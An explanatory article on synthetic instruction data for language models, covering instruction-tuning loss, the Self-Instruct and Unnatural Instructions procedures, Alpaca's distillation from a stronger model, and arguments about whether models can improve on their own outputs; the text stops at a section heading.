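# Synthetic Instruction Data for Language Models: Self-Instruct, Complexity, Personas and Model Weaknesses

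## Instruction tuning and its need for data

Synthetic instruction data are requests and answers that a language model writes and developers use to train that model or another to do what people ask. A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next in a text. A model trained only to predict text often fails to answer requests, and further training on requests paired with good answers corrects this. People wrote most of these examples until the end of 2022, but models now write most of them. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) describes the data for this stage of training as mostly synthetic chat.

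### What a base model does with a request

Pretraining produces a base model. The developer trains a network on a very large body of text, much of it from the web, adjusting the network's parameters so that it gives a higher probability to the token that comes next in the text. To use the base model, a person types the beginning of a text, and the model extends it one token at a time.

A base model treats a request as text to continue, and the most likely continuation may not be an answer. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) give examples from GPT-3, a base model with 175 billion parameters, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the OpenAI paper that introduced InstructGPT. One prompt asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels through time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 continued with three more writing assignments, one of them about a child with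 an imaginary friend. Another prompt showed a piece of code and asked what a list in it was for, and GPT-3 returned four multiple-choice answers without choosing one. Both continuations are plausible on a web page, since writing assignments can appear in lists and questions about code can appear in tests. The researchers chose these prompts to illustrate this behavior, and they note that GPT-3 answers the code question about half the time.

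Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, gave a milder example in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022). When asked to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, GPT-3 might instead explain the theories of gravity, relativity and the Big Bang.

The objective does not require answers to be correct either. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025) point out in *Position* that good textbooks deliberately include wrong answers to explain the mistakes. A base model that answers a question wrongly and then explains why the answer is wrong may be reproducing its training text faithfully. Base models can also fail to stop when they should. Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) ran GPT-3 on a set of language tasks in *Self-Instruct*, the paper that made model-written instructions popular, and it usually produced irrelevant, repetitive text that continued past any sensible end.

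### The training and its loss

Instruction tuning is further training of a base model on pairs of instructions and responses. An instruction, also called a prompt, is a request together with any input it needs, and a response is the answer the model should learn to give. Instruction tuning is a form of supervised fine-tuning, which means the training data includes the desired outputs. A chat template, a fixed format with special markers, shows where the instruction ends and the response begins.

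The model still predicts the next token. What changes is which predictions count. Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, give the usual loss, which in slightly simpler notation is

$$
L(\theta) = -\,\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{|y_i|}\log p_\theta\left(y_{i,j}\mid x_i,\,y_{i,1},\dots,y_{i,j-1}\right)}{\sum_{i=1}^{N}|y_i|}
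$$

Here $x_i$ is the $i$-th instruction, $y_i$ its response, $y_{i,j}$ the $j$-th token of that response, $|y_i|$ the number of tokens in the response, and $\theta$ the model's parameters. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the inner sum is the log-probability of the response given the instruction. Training lowers the loss by making the supplied responses more probable. A token with probability 0.5 under the model adds 0.69 to the total before averaging, and one with probability 0.01 adds 4.6.

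The instruction appears only as a condition, to the right of the bar. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023) expresses this with a mask that multiplies each token's term by 1 if the token is in the response and by 0 otherwise. The model therefore learns to imitate whoever wrote the responses and is not directly trained to write instructions. Long responses also carry more weight, because a 400-token response adds ten times as many terms to the sum as a 40-token one.

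Instruction tuning may have to teach a model surprisingly little. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) described InstructGPT's training as a way to "unlock" abilities that GPT-3 already had, since it used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining. Hewitt, Liu and colleagues tested this idea in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (2024) on Llama-2-7B, a base model from 2023. They tuned one copy on 1,030 instruction-response pairs and used a model judge to compare other versions with it. The unmodified base model won 2.4% of the comparisons. A copy trained on the responses alone, without the instructions, won 43.3%, where 50% would mean equal quality. Adding three hand-written rules to the base model raised its win rate to 24.4%. The rules make an ending gradually more likely, penalise repetition and shift the probabilities of 15 words.

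The base model could apparently match answers to requests before any tuning. About 80% of the time, it gave an instruction's own response a higher probability than the response to another, randomly chosen instruction, which was slightly more often than the tuned model did. Not every dataset brings out this ability, though. A copy tuned only on chess games had a win rate of 2.1%, no better than the base model's. A large improvement over a base model is therefore weak evidence that the instructions in a synthetic dataset were well chosen.

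Base models have also changed. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) reports that a growing number of mainstream models are trained on instruction data during mid-training, a late phase of pretraining on selected material. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a mid-training mixture of ordinary pretraining text and a large collection of instruction-response pairs. In *Index SLM Technical Report*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of instruction data by training two models of 1.9 billion parameters on the same schedule. They filtered all instruction-like text out of the corpus for one model and added a share of instruction data in the final phase for the other. The model trained with instruction data averaged 64.92 on six multiple-choice tests, compared with 50.61 for the model trained without it. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, it scored 28.20, compared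 with 12.59. A model that a recent paper calls "base" may therefore already have had substantial instruction training, so a new instruction dataset may improve it less.

### Where the pairs came from before models wrote them

The easiest source of instruction data was the stock of datasets that researchers had already built for standard language-processing tasks such as translation, summarisation and sentiment classification. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) wrote ten templates for each of 62 datasets to turn their entries into requests, and used the results to train a model named FLAN. In *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021) put out an open call for templates for their model, T0, and 36 contributors wrote 2,073 of them for 177 datasets. For example, a dataset might hold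 pairs of sentences with a label for whether the second follows from the first. A template puts the two sentences into a question and converts the label into "yes", "maybe" or "no". One template yields thousands of training pairs, but they all ask for the same thing. The T0 collection also excluded programming languages and every human language except English.

*Super-NaturalInstructions* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) collected more tasks and described them more fully. The public dataset has 1,616 tasks of 76 types in 55 languages. Each task has a definition, 57 words long on average, and usually examples of right and wrong outputs. The dataset was built by 88 contributors, some of them students working for course credit, and each submission went through four to six rounds of review over several days.

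Unlike these collections, InstructGPT's data started from what users wanted. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used requests that customers typed into a test page, plus others written by paid contractors. They needed the contractors' requests at the start because people rarely sent plain instructions to a model that did not follow them. About 40 contractors wrote example answers to roughly 13,000 prompts for supervised training, and ranked the models' outputs on another set of prompts for a later stage of reinforcement learning. About 57% of the customers' requests were for open-ended writing or brainstorming, and only about 18% were for classification or question answering, the main tasks in the public datasets. OpenAI did not release the data, so outside researchers could not reuse it or measure how much it contributed to InstructGPT's quality.

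Ouyang and colleagues also tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples each from the FLAN and T0 collections. Human raters compared the results with a GPT-3 tuned on the 13,000 contractor-answered prompts. They preferred the FLAN version only 29.8% of the time and the T0 version 26.8%, so the far smaller dataset did better. But the test requests came from the same customer base as the training requests, though from different customers. Academic data did better on academic tasks. Wang and colleagues report that their 11-billion-parameter model, tuned on such tasks, beat the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT by 9.9 points on 119 English tasks that it had not trained on.

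### What a generation process must supply

A process that replaces these people has to write an instruction, write a response, throw out bad pairs and stop at some point. The human projects did all four. The filter for InstructGPT removed prompts that shared a long opening, capped each user at 200 prompts and deleted personal details. In Super-NaturalInstructions, automatic checks and reviewers did the filtering. Collection ended when money or patience ran out. A model can keep writing for very little money, so its developer has to set a number of items in advance or stop when new ones mostly repeat old ones. Filtering also matters more. For the chat version of their small model, Li and colleagues gathered over ten million pairs and kept fewer than 100,000.

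The instruction and the response can come from different sources. In InstructGPT's data, a customer often wrote the instruction and a contractor wrote the response. In T0's data, a volunteer wrote the template and the answer came from an existing dataset. Because the loss does not cover the instruction, the student, which is the model in training, does not learn to reproduce it. The generator, which writes the instructions, therefore only needs to produce requests worth answering. The teacher, which writes the responses, must meet a higher standard because the student learns to copy its words. In Self-Instruct, GPT-3 was the generator, teacher and student. When the teacher is a different model from the student, usually a stronger one, the training is called distillation.

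### How researchers score the results

ROUGE-L measures how much a text overlaps with a reference text, using the longest series of words that occurs in both in the same order. Because the score depends on shared wording, it suits short answers better than essays. It can also detect near-copies among instructions.

Human raters either score a response on a scale (1 to 7 for InstructGPT) or choose between two responses. Human rating is slow and expensive, and OpenAI's raters agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. A strong language model can act as the judge instead. AlpacaEval measures how often the judge prefers a model's responses to another model's on 805 prompts, and in MT-Bench the judge scores responses to 80 two-turn questions from 1 to 10. Model judges tend to favour longer responses, so some versions of AlpacaEval correct for length.

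*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, which checks responses with programs instead of judges. Its 541 prompts contain 25 kinds of requirement, such as a word limit, a ban on commas or output in a given data format. A response under the word limit passes that check even if it is false. *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) still uses IFEval, along with IFBench, a harder successor with 58 kinds of requirement.

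MATH consists of competition mathematics problems. The model works through each problem and puts its final answer in a marked box for checking. *On the Opportunities and Challenges of Prefill-to-Autoregressive Cross-Model Transfer* (2026) still uses this format. In HumanEval, the model writes short Python functions, which are run against tests.

### Why the comparison has to be matched

Suppose a model trained on unusually demanding instructions beats its rivals. The instructions may be the reason, but perhaps a stronger teacher wrote the responses, or the responses were longer, or there were twice as many of them, and easy instructions would have done as well under the same conditions. Attributing the improvement to the instructions requires a matched comparison, in which the datasets differ only in how somebody chose the instructions, while the teacher, the amount of data and the training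 stay the same.

The other factors also affect scores a lot. Chatterjee and colleagues kept the data fixed and changed only the weights that the loss gives to instruction tokens and response tokens. On one dataset of 52,000 pairs, the average score of Mistral-7B over five benchmarks rose from 53.24 to 64.02. They used the same benchmark scores to choose the best of 35 weightings, which somewhat overstates the gain, but it is still as large as many that papers attribute to better data. The amount of data also matters, and its effect depends on the test. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) found that training on a selected subset improved results on knowledge tests, while training on the full dataset gave better results on IFEval. Whether selection appears to help can therefore depend on which test a paper reports. *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhong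 and colleagues, 2023) described the effects of such choices as still under debate.

Wei and colleagues tested early on whether FLAN had gained from its instructions or only from training on many tasks. They trained again on the same tasks with the instructions removed. One version was trained on only inputs and outputs, and another had the name of the dataset before each input. Both did substantially worse than FLAN on new kinds of task. The first version was not given instructions until the test, which may account for part of its drop. The version with dataset names is better evidence that the instructions helped, because it did worse even when the test used those names too.

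Self-Instruct only partly controls its comparison with the human-written collections. Wang and colleagues tuned the same GPT-3 model on about 50,000 examples from each dataset, which kept the base model the same and the amount of data roughly equal. The responses still came from different sources, so the results rank whole datasets but cannot isolate the effect of the instructions.

The test must also be independent of the training data. A benchmark is held out if its items played no part in generating or selecting the training examples. The human-written collections allowed a stricter test, on whole types of task that the model had not been trained on. Wei and colleagues trained FLAN on no translation tasks before testing it on translation. For Super-NaturalInstructions, Wang and colleagues set aside 12 categories of task for testing and dropped every training task that came from the same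 source dataset as a test task.

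## How Self-Instruct works and what it achieved

Self-Instruct reduced the human contribution to 175 seed tasks, the human-written examples from which the generation process starts. Wang and colleagues had an untuned GPT-3 write about 52,000 more instructions with inputs and responses, then tuned the same model on them. Because no stronger model supplied answers, any gains had to come from the seed tasks, the rules of the procedure or abilities GPT-3 already had.

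### Writing the instructions

The researchers and their labmates at the University of Washington wrote the seed tasks without consulting existing datasets, and tried to cover varied uses of a language model. Each seed task has an instruction and one instance, which consists of a response and, if the instruction needs one, an input. Of the tasks, 25 are classification tasks, where the response is a label from a small fixed set, such as "positive" or "negative". The other 150 need other kinds of responses, such as an email turning down a job offer.

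The task pool starts with the seed tasks. At each step, a program draws eight instructions from the pool, six human-written and two generated, and numbers them under the line "Come up with a series of tasks". The prompt ends with "Task 9:", and GPT-3 continues the list, much as it continued the request for a frog story with more assignments. This tendency makes it a poor assistant but lets it generate new instructions. The program stops the output when GPT-3 reaches task 16, so each prompt yields at most seven new instructions. Those that pass the filter join the pool and can appear in later prompts.

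The two generated examples are meant to increase variety. The six human-written ones probably keep the list from drifting, since errors in generated instructions could otherwise compound. GPT-3 also samples with some randomness at this stage, and a penalty on tokens that have already appeared makes new wording more likely.

### Writing the inputs and responses

GPT-3 next sorts the new instructions into classification tasks and others. The prompt shows 12 classification and 19 other instructions from the seed tasks, each followed by the question "Is it classification?" and the answer. The new instruction comes last, and GPT-3 answers yes or no. The answer determines whether GPT-3 writes the task's input or output first.

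For most tasks, GPT-3 writes the input first and then the response. The prompt contains complete examples from other tasks, followed by the new instruction. If the instruction is to sort a list, GPT-3 makes up a list and then sorts it. If the instruction needs no input, GPT-3 writes only the response.

This order works badly for classification. When the task was to detect grammatical errors, GPT-3 usually made up a grammatical sentence, so nearly every example would have had the same label. A student model trained on such examples could lower its loss by answering "no error" regardless of the sentence. For classification tasks, Wang and colleagues therefore had GPT-3 write the possible labels first and then an input to fit each one. For a sentiment task, it might write "mixed", "positive" and "negative", and then a sentence for each. Every label gets an example this way, although the sentence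 may still not fit its label. The researchers list unbalanced labels as a problem they observed, so the reversal seems to have reduced the bias without removing it.

While GPT-3 writes instances, the program stops it as soon as it starts another "Task:" line or reaches 300 tokens. This setting matters for the results because GPT-3 would otherwise keep writing after the answer. With it, the training responses usually end where the answer ends.

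### The duplicate filter, worked by hand

A new instruction enters the pool only if its ROUGE-L score against every instruction already there is below 0.7. In its usual form, the score for two texts $a$ and $b$ is

$$
\text{ROUGE-L}(a,b) = \frac{2\,\mathrm{LCS}(a,b)}{|a|+|b|}
$$

where $|a|$ and $|b|$ are the lengths in words and $\mathrm{LCS}(a,b)$ is the length of the longest shared series, in which gaps are allowed. The score runs from 0 for no shared words to 1 for identical texts.

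Suppose the pool contains "Write an email to your boss" and GPT-3 generates "Write an email to your landlord". Each has six words, and they share the first five in order, so the score is 2 × 5 / (6 + 6) = 0.83. The filter rejects the new instruction as a duplicate, although an email to a landlord would probably be about something else. "Compose a message for your manager" shares only "your" with the first instruction, so it scores 2 × 1 / 12, or about 0.17, and passes even though the task is the same. A lightly edited copy can also pass, because two six-word instructions that differ in two words score 0.67.

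The filter thus limits repeated wording but controls repeated content only indirectly. *Fine-T2I* (2026), which describes a dataset of prompts for image generation, avoids word-overlap filters because they may delete prompts that share a template but differ in an important detail. Its filter converts each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and treats two prompts as duplicates if the cosine similarity of their embeddings exceeds 0.8. About 5.6 million prompts remained. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), a report on a 300-billion-parameter language model, used embeddings to find near-duplicates in synthetic instruction data. Removing the most similar 10% to 20% did not harm the model's core abilities. This result shows how redundant such data can be, but not whether embeddings work better than word overlap.

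Self-Instruct also uses several simpler filters. It drops instructions that are too long or too short, and those that mention images, pictures or graphs, which GPT-3 could not process. It also drops identical instances, instances that give different responses to the same input, and responses that only repeat the input. None of these filters checks whether a response is correct or how demanding an instruction is. Evol-Instruct, a later method, tries to make instructions more demanding by rewriting them.

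### The dataset and its errors

The process produced 52,445 instructions and 82,439 instances for about $600 in OpenAI charges, or less than a cent per instance. About 22% of the instructions were classification tasks. The instructions averaged 15.9 words and the responses 18.9.

To assess variety, Wang and colleagues looked for each instruction's main verb and its object, such as "write" and "story". About half of the instructions had both. Instructions that paired one of the 20 most common verbs with one of that verb's four most common objects made up 14% of the whole dataset. So no small group of phrases dominated, though this again measures variety in wording.

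One of the researchers also checked a random sample of 200 instructions, with one instance each. 92% described a valid task, 79% had a suitable input, and 58% had a correct and acceptable response. All three parts were valid in 54%, with a margin of error of about seven percentage points. If the sample was typical, roughly 38,000 of the 82,439 instances had at least one flaw.

Some of the errors are obvious. For the instruction "The house on fire! go!", the response was a plan for fetching water in a pan. For "What is your salary?", it was Python code. The researchers argue that most of the faulty examples were in the right format or partly correct, so they could still teach a model to follow instructions. This argument is more convincing if GPT-3 mainly had to learn the form of an answer.

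### The result on academic tasks

Wang and colleagues tuned GPT-3 on the data through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, making two passes and computing the loss only on the responses. They varied the layout of the prompts, for example by leaving out the word "Task:" in some, so that the model would not depend on one format. They then tested it on the 119 English test tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions, giving it each task's definition but no worked examples. The scores are ROUGE-L against the reference answers, from 0 to 100.

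| Model | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| GPT-3, untuned | 6.8 |
| GPT-3 tuned on T0 data | 37.9 |
| GPT-3 tuned on Self-Instruct data | 39.9 |
| InstructGPT-001 | 40.8 |
| GPT-3 tuned on Super-NaturalInstructions | 49.5 |
| GPT-3 tuned on Self-Instruct data and Super-NaturalInstructions | 51.6 |

The researchers considered InstructGPT-001 the version of OpenAI's model closest to their own set-up, because it came from supervised tuning on human-written answers. Self-Instruct nearly matched it without those answers. Tuning on the training tasks of Super-NaturalInstructions gave a higher score, which is unsurprising because the test has the same style and format. Adding the synthetic data raised the score by another 2.1 points, but the combined model also trained on more data, so the gain may not be due to the content of the synthetic instructions.

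### How much of the gain is answering and stopping

GPT-3's original score of 6.8 is a poor measure of its ability, so the rise to 39.9 is weak evidence of a large improvement. In the Super-NaturalInstructions paper, Wang and colleagues tested a trivial program that copies each test item's input as its answer. It scored 14.2, about twice GPT-3's score.

GPT-3 scored so low because it mostly wrote irrelevant, repetitive text without stopping, and ROUGE-L lowers the score for extra words. Wang and colleagues let it write up to 1,024 tokens. Suppose the reference answer is "Yes" and a model writes "Yes" followed by 99 unrelated words. The two texts share one word, so the score is 2 × 1 / (1 + 100) ≈ 0.02, or about 2 on the 0-to-100 scale. If the model had stopped after "Yes", it would have scored 100. GPT-3 could therefore have given many correct answers and still scored close to zero.

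An earlier test suggests that it did know many of them. When Wang and colleagues added two worked examples to each task definition, untuned GPT-3 scored 45.0 on the same 119 tasks. InstructGPT scored 52.1 under the same conditions, a lead of 7.1 points, compared with 34 points without examples. The two sets of scores are not strictly comparable, because the earlier test used only 20 items per task and capped responses at 128 tokens, which reduces the penalty for failing to stop. Worked examples also reveal the expected labels, and copying the answer from one of them scored 28.5. Still, GPT-3 reached 45.0 with two examples and no training, so it did not need 82,439 instances to acquire the underlying abilities.

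Results on another base model agree with this. *How Far Can Camels Go?*, which has the same first author as Self-Instruct, tested the dataset on LLaMA-13B in 2023. The benchmarks suited a base model better. Three of the five came with worked examples, one was multiple-choice, and one asked for the rest of a Python function, which is ordinary text continuation. Training on Self-Instruct data lowered all five scores:

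| Benchmark | LLaMA-13B | After Self-Instruct data |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge of 57 subjects) | 42.3 | 30.4 |
| GSM (school arithmetic) | 14.5 | 11.0 |
| BIG-bench Hard (reasoning) | 39.3 | 30.7 |
| TyDiQA (questions in 11 languages) | 43.2 | 41.3 |
| HumanEval (Python functions) | 28.6 | 12.5 |

The data did not help where the base model could already respond in the right form, and its errors may have done harm. The paper suggests that the cause was low data quality, since an untuned model wrote all of the data. The tuned model also produced toxic text more often than the base model on prompts designed to elicit it (89.3% compared with 82.6%). LLaMA was trained on another model's output, so the experiment tests the dataset, not self-generation.

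An experiment in *Unnatural Instructions* (Honovich, Scialom and colleagues, 2022), a project from the same month, helps explain how GPT-3 could learn from its own writing when to stop. The researchers had untuned GPT-3 write instructions with inputs, then compared two models as sources of the responses. Models trained on responses from text-davinci-002, an instruction-tuned version of GPT-3, scored 44.2 on tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions, while those trained on responses from untuned GPT-3 scored 4.1. The untuned model's responses often began with the right answer and then ran on into repetition or side issues.

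In that experiment, GPT-3 responded to a prompt that contained only the new task, whereas the Self-Instruct prompt also included complete examples from other tasks, and the program cut off the output where the next task began. These differences probably account for most of the contrast, though nobody tested them separately. If so, the prompt and the stopping rule produced short, finished answers, and tuning trained GPT-3 to write such answers without either.

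Very narrow data can have a similar effect. Hewitt and colleagues tuned Llama-2-7B only on writing poems from titles, and it then answered requests for recipes and biographies normally. It won 22.9% of comparisons against a version tuned on general instructions, and a copy tuned only on school arithmetic won 23.7%. Both shares were nearly ten times the untuned model's.

These results fit a broader idea, the superficial alignment hypothesis. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) describes it as the view that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it which formats to use with people. Critics reply that on many tasks a model needs much further training before its performance levels off. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) found support for both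 sides. Simple changes to a base model reproduced a large part of the effect of alignment training, especially on safety and toxicity, but a clear gap remained on mathematics and other tasks that need knowledge.

Nobody has measured exactly how much of the 33-point gain comes from form and how much from content. *Becoming self-instruct* (2023) proposes a score that would help, based on the ratio of responses that look like answers to responses that look like continuations, regardless of their quality. Self-Instruct does not report this score. Most of the gain on these tasks probably still came from learning to answer and then stop, because much of GPT-3's initial deficit disappeared when it had two examples to follow.

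### The result on tasks for ordinary users

Academic tasks lean heavily towards classification, so Wang and colleagues also wrote 252 new tasks in areas such as email, social media, entertainment and programming. Two of the researchers rated the models' responses to the new tasks without knowing which model had produced them. They gave an A to valid and satisfying responses, a B to acceptable ones with minor errors, a C to relevant ones with significant errors and a D to irrelevant or invalid ones. They agreed moderately on the exact grade and substantially on whether a response deserved at least a B. The 252 tasks later became nearly a third of the AlpacaEval prompts.

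When ratings of A and B both count as acceptable, the Self-Instruct model came within 5% of InstructGPT-001. It did much better than GPT-3 tuned on T0 data or on Super-NaturalInstructions, although the model tuned on Super-NaturalInstructions had beaten it on the academic test. Later versions of InstructGPT did better than both the Self-Instruct model and InstructGPT-001.

This test is more informative than the academic one because all the tuned models had learned to answer. But it still penalises models for failing to stop, because a response that begins correctly and then goes off topic earns a C, which counts as a failure. The test was also closer to the Self-Instruct data than to rival datasets. The same group wrote the seed tasks and the test with similar uses in mind, and the average ROUGE-L score between a seed instruction and its closest match in the test was 0.34, compared with 0.21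 for Super-NaturalInstructions. There was little direct leakage, since the two sets shared only one instruction, "answer the following question", which was followed by different questions. However, the seed tasks may have steered GPT-3 towards the kinds of request in the test.

### More instructions or better responses

Wang and colleagues then trained GPT-3 on samples of different sizes, starting with the 175 seed tasks alone. On the 252 user tasks, ratings improved steadily with more data but almost levelled off after 16,000 instructions, so the last two-thirds of the dataset added very little. On the academic tasks, the gain levelled off much earlier, at a few hundred instructions. This would be expected if academic scores depended mainly on the form of the answer, which a model can learn from few examples. The researchers suggest instead that more generated tasks did not help because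 they were unlike the academic ones.

Self-Instruct also tried improving the responses. InstructGPT-003, the best general-purpose model available to the researchers, rewrote the response to every instance, while the instructions and inputs stayed the same. GPT-3 tuned on the new data did 10% better in the human ratings than GPT-3 tuned on the original data.

This experiment comes close to isolating the teacher's effect, because it changed only the responses and kept the student, the instructions and the number of examples fixed. The new responses may have been longer as well as more accurate, so the gain may not come from correctness alone. Still, better answers to the existing instructions helped noticeably when adding more instructions of the same kind had almost stopped helping. Because a stronger model wrote the responses, this is distillation rather than self-generation. Alpaca, a 2023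 model, took this approach from the start, using instructions from the Self-Instruct method and, as *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision* (2023) notes, responses from the same stronger model.

### Common tasks and rare ones

Wang and colleagues worried that the gains from Self-Instruct might be concentrated on common tasks, and that the tuned model might be unreliable on unusual or creative requests. Language models do best on things that appear often in their training text, so a model that generates its own instruction data will probably propose familiar tasks more often and answer them more accurately. None of the filters address this problem, and Wang and colleagues did not test for it. They also warned that the loop could amplify social stereotypes, because generated instructions go back into the prompts, and that the method might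 work best with large models.

*DS²-Instruct* (2026) gives some later evidence of the concentration. It compares its own method for specialised subjects with a version of Self-Instruct adapted to them, and describes the mathematics instructions from the adapted version as clustered around common patterns. It counts verbs and objects as the original paper did, so the finding concerns wording more than mathematical content.

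One remedy is to draw variety from existing documents rather than from a model's own proposals. *FineInstructions* (2026) fitted 4.3 million instruction templates to documents from a pretraining corpus and obtained about 1.08 billion instructions, roughly 20,000 times as many as Self-Instruct. No template accounts for more than 0.09% of them, and most templates appear fewer than 1,000 times. Such a dataset includes rare kinds of request, but template counts do not measure how well a student model learns them.

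Researchers still use Self-Instruct as a baseline, but often in modified form. *UniData* (2026) replaced GPT-3 with GPT-4 because GPT-3 was no longer available. GPT-4 already follows instructions, so such a comparison tests Self-Instruct's prompts and filters but not its central idea, that an untuned model can produce its own training data.

### Unnatural Instructions

Honovich and colleagues published their dataset in December 2022 as well. Their procedure resembles Self-Instruct, but they wanted a cheap replacement for the crowd workers who build instruction datasets and did not try to make a model improve on its own output.

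| | Self-Instruct | Unnatural Instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Seeds | 175 newly written tasks | 15 examples from Super-NaturalInstructions |
| Examples per prompt | 8 | 3 |
| Generator and teacher | Untuned GPT-3 | text-davinci-002, already instruction-tuned |
| Student | GPT-3 | T5-LM, 11 billion parameters |
| Duplicates removed | ROUGE-L of 0.7 or more | Exact copies only |
| Instances | 82,439 | 68,478, or 240,670 with rephrasings |
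| Fully correct in a sample of 200 | 54% | 56.5% |

The generator gets three examples and writes a fourth, consisting of an instruction, an input and any limits on the answer, such as "True or False". It writes this part with a lot of randomness to increase variety. The model writes the response in a separate step, always taking the most probable next token to increase accuracy. Writing everything in one step lowered the student's score from 46.9 to 45.2.

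The share of correct examples in Unnatural Instructions was about the same as in Self-Instruct, even though its teacher was instruction-tuned. Of the 200 Unnatural Instructions examples judged, 43 had a wrong response and 35 had an input that did not fit the instruction. Different people judged the two samples, perhaps by different standards, and the tasks differed too.

Honovich and colleagues compared their data with human-written data more carefully than Self-Instruct did. They trained the same 11-billion-parameter model on 64,000 examples from each source, with the same settings. The model trained on synthetic data scored slightly lower on Super-NaturalInstructions' own test (51.9 compared with 54.0) but higher on LMentry, a test of basic language skills (42.0 compared with 34.6). They estimated that a synthetic example cost about two cents and a human-written one 50 cents or more. The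 model's scores also kept rising in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of data, up to 64,000 examples. GPT-3's scores had levelled off after a few hundred instructions on a similar test, but the student, the teacher and the kind of task were all different.

To test the effect of wording, a model rephrased each instruction in two less formal ways, while the inputs and responses stayed the same. The score on LMentry rose from 42.0 to 50.7, and the rephrasings still helped there when the number of examples was equal. The score on the Super-NaturalInstructions test fell from 51.9 to 49.3. The original instructions were written in the style of their seeds, which helped on a test in that style but hurt elsewhere.

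Their experiment with untuned GPT-3 also separates the generator's effect from the teacher's. With text-davinci-002 as the teacher and 2,000 training examples, students scored 48.7 when it also wrote the instructions and 44.2 when untuned GPT-3 wrote them, so the better generator raised the score by 4.5 points. Using untuned GPT-3 as the teacher too lowered the score by another 40 points, mostly because its responses did not stop.

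## Learning from a model's own outputs and from a stronger model's

The Self-Instruct procedure does not specify which model writes the data. Originally, GPT-3 was trained on instructions and responses it had generated itself. In the experiment with rewritten responses, GPT-3 still supplied the instructions, but a stronger model, text-davinci-003 (Self-Instruct's InstructGPT-003), wrote the responses. A stronger model can also write both.

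Researchers have often confused learning from a model's own outputs with learning from a stronger model's. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) lists Self-Instruct among attempts to imitate OpenAI's best systems, although Self-Instruct's main model learned only from untuned GPT-3.

### Alpaca

In March 2023, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues at Stanford used the Self-Instruct procedure to train one model on data written by another (*Alpaca*, 2023). They gave the 175 Self-Instruct seed tasks to text-davinci-003, which wrote 52,000 instructions and their responses for less than $500. They then tuned LLaMA-7B, a base model from Meta, on this data, which took three hours on eight processors and cost less than $100.

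Five of the researchers compared Alpaca's responses with its teacher's on the Self-Instruct user tasks, without knowing which model had written each one. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and text-davinci-003 won 89. This near tie made cheap copying look very effective, but the test was small and leaned towards everyday writing tasks, where a fluent answer is usually a good one. Taori and colleagues also found that Alpaca made up facts more often than its teacher. For example, it said the capital of Tanzania was Dar es Salaam, though it has been Dodoma since 1974. Alpaca also learned to give short answers, as its teacher did.

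OpenAI's terms prohibited using its outputs to develop competing models, which was one reason Alpaca's developers banned commercial use of the model.

### Can a model learn from its own text?

A common objection to self-generation is that a model cannot learn from its own text what it does not already know. Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, state it formally. Let $X$ be the truth about a task, such as which answers are correct, and let $Z_t$ be the model after $t$ rounds of training on its own data. The mutual information $I(X;Z_t)$ measures how much knowing the model reduces uncertainty about the truth. The argument then has four premises:

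1. The data that the model writes depend on $X$ only through the model. Sampling adds randomness, but random choices carry no information about which answers are correct.
2. The next model, $Z_{t+1}$, depends only on the current model, the data it wrote and more randomness of the same kind.
3. Nothing computed from $Z_t$ alone can contain more information about $X$ than $Z_t$ does. This is the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, and it gives $I(X;Z_{t+1}) \le I(X;Z_t)$.
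4. A model needs more information about a task to get better at it.

The first three premises establish that information cannot increase in a closed loop. Li, Sun and Deng add that finite samples and imperfect training will usually lose some information, so they expect performance to decline over repeated rounds. They report training a model on its own earlier judgements of whether responses met a user's requirements. The model grew stricter each round until it rejected nearly everything, although the responses stayed the same. They give no figures for this experiment.

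The fourth premise is false in general, because a model can contain information that it does not use well. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 40% of the time and gives each of three wrong answers 20% of the time. The most common answer among 100 responses is then right about 99% of the time. Training the model on that answer can raise its accuracy on the question from 40% towards 100% without any outside information. The same procedure lowers accuracy when the most common answer is wrong.

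Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, call this sharpening. The model scores its own responses, for instance by the probability it assigns to each one as a whole, and then trains on those with the highest scores. Scoring a response is easy, but finding the most probable one can be extremely hard because there are so many possible responses. After training, the model doesn't have to repeat the search each time. In their tests, choosing the most probable of 50 sampled responses often beat the usual method of picking the most probable token at each step.

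Sharpening works only if the model's scores track quality and the model already produces good responses often enough for sampling to find them. If a model produces a good response 2% of the time, 50 samples have a 64% chance of including one. If it does so once in 10,000 attempts, the chance is about 0.5%.

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) object in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that standard information theory assumes an observer with unlimited computing power, who already knows anything that follows from known rules. By that standard, AlphaZero learned almost nothing when it reached superhuman strength at board games from the rules alone. The paper proposes a measure of how much structure a learner with limited computation can extract from data, and shows that computation can increase this amount. A high value does not mean that the structure is useful for a particular task, so the measure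 cannot show in advance that a model's own data will help.

### Filtering by the model itself

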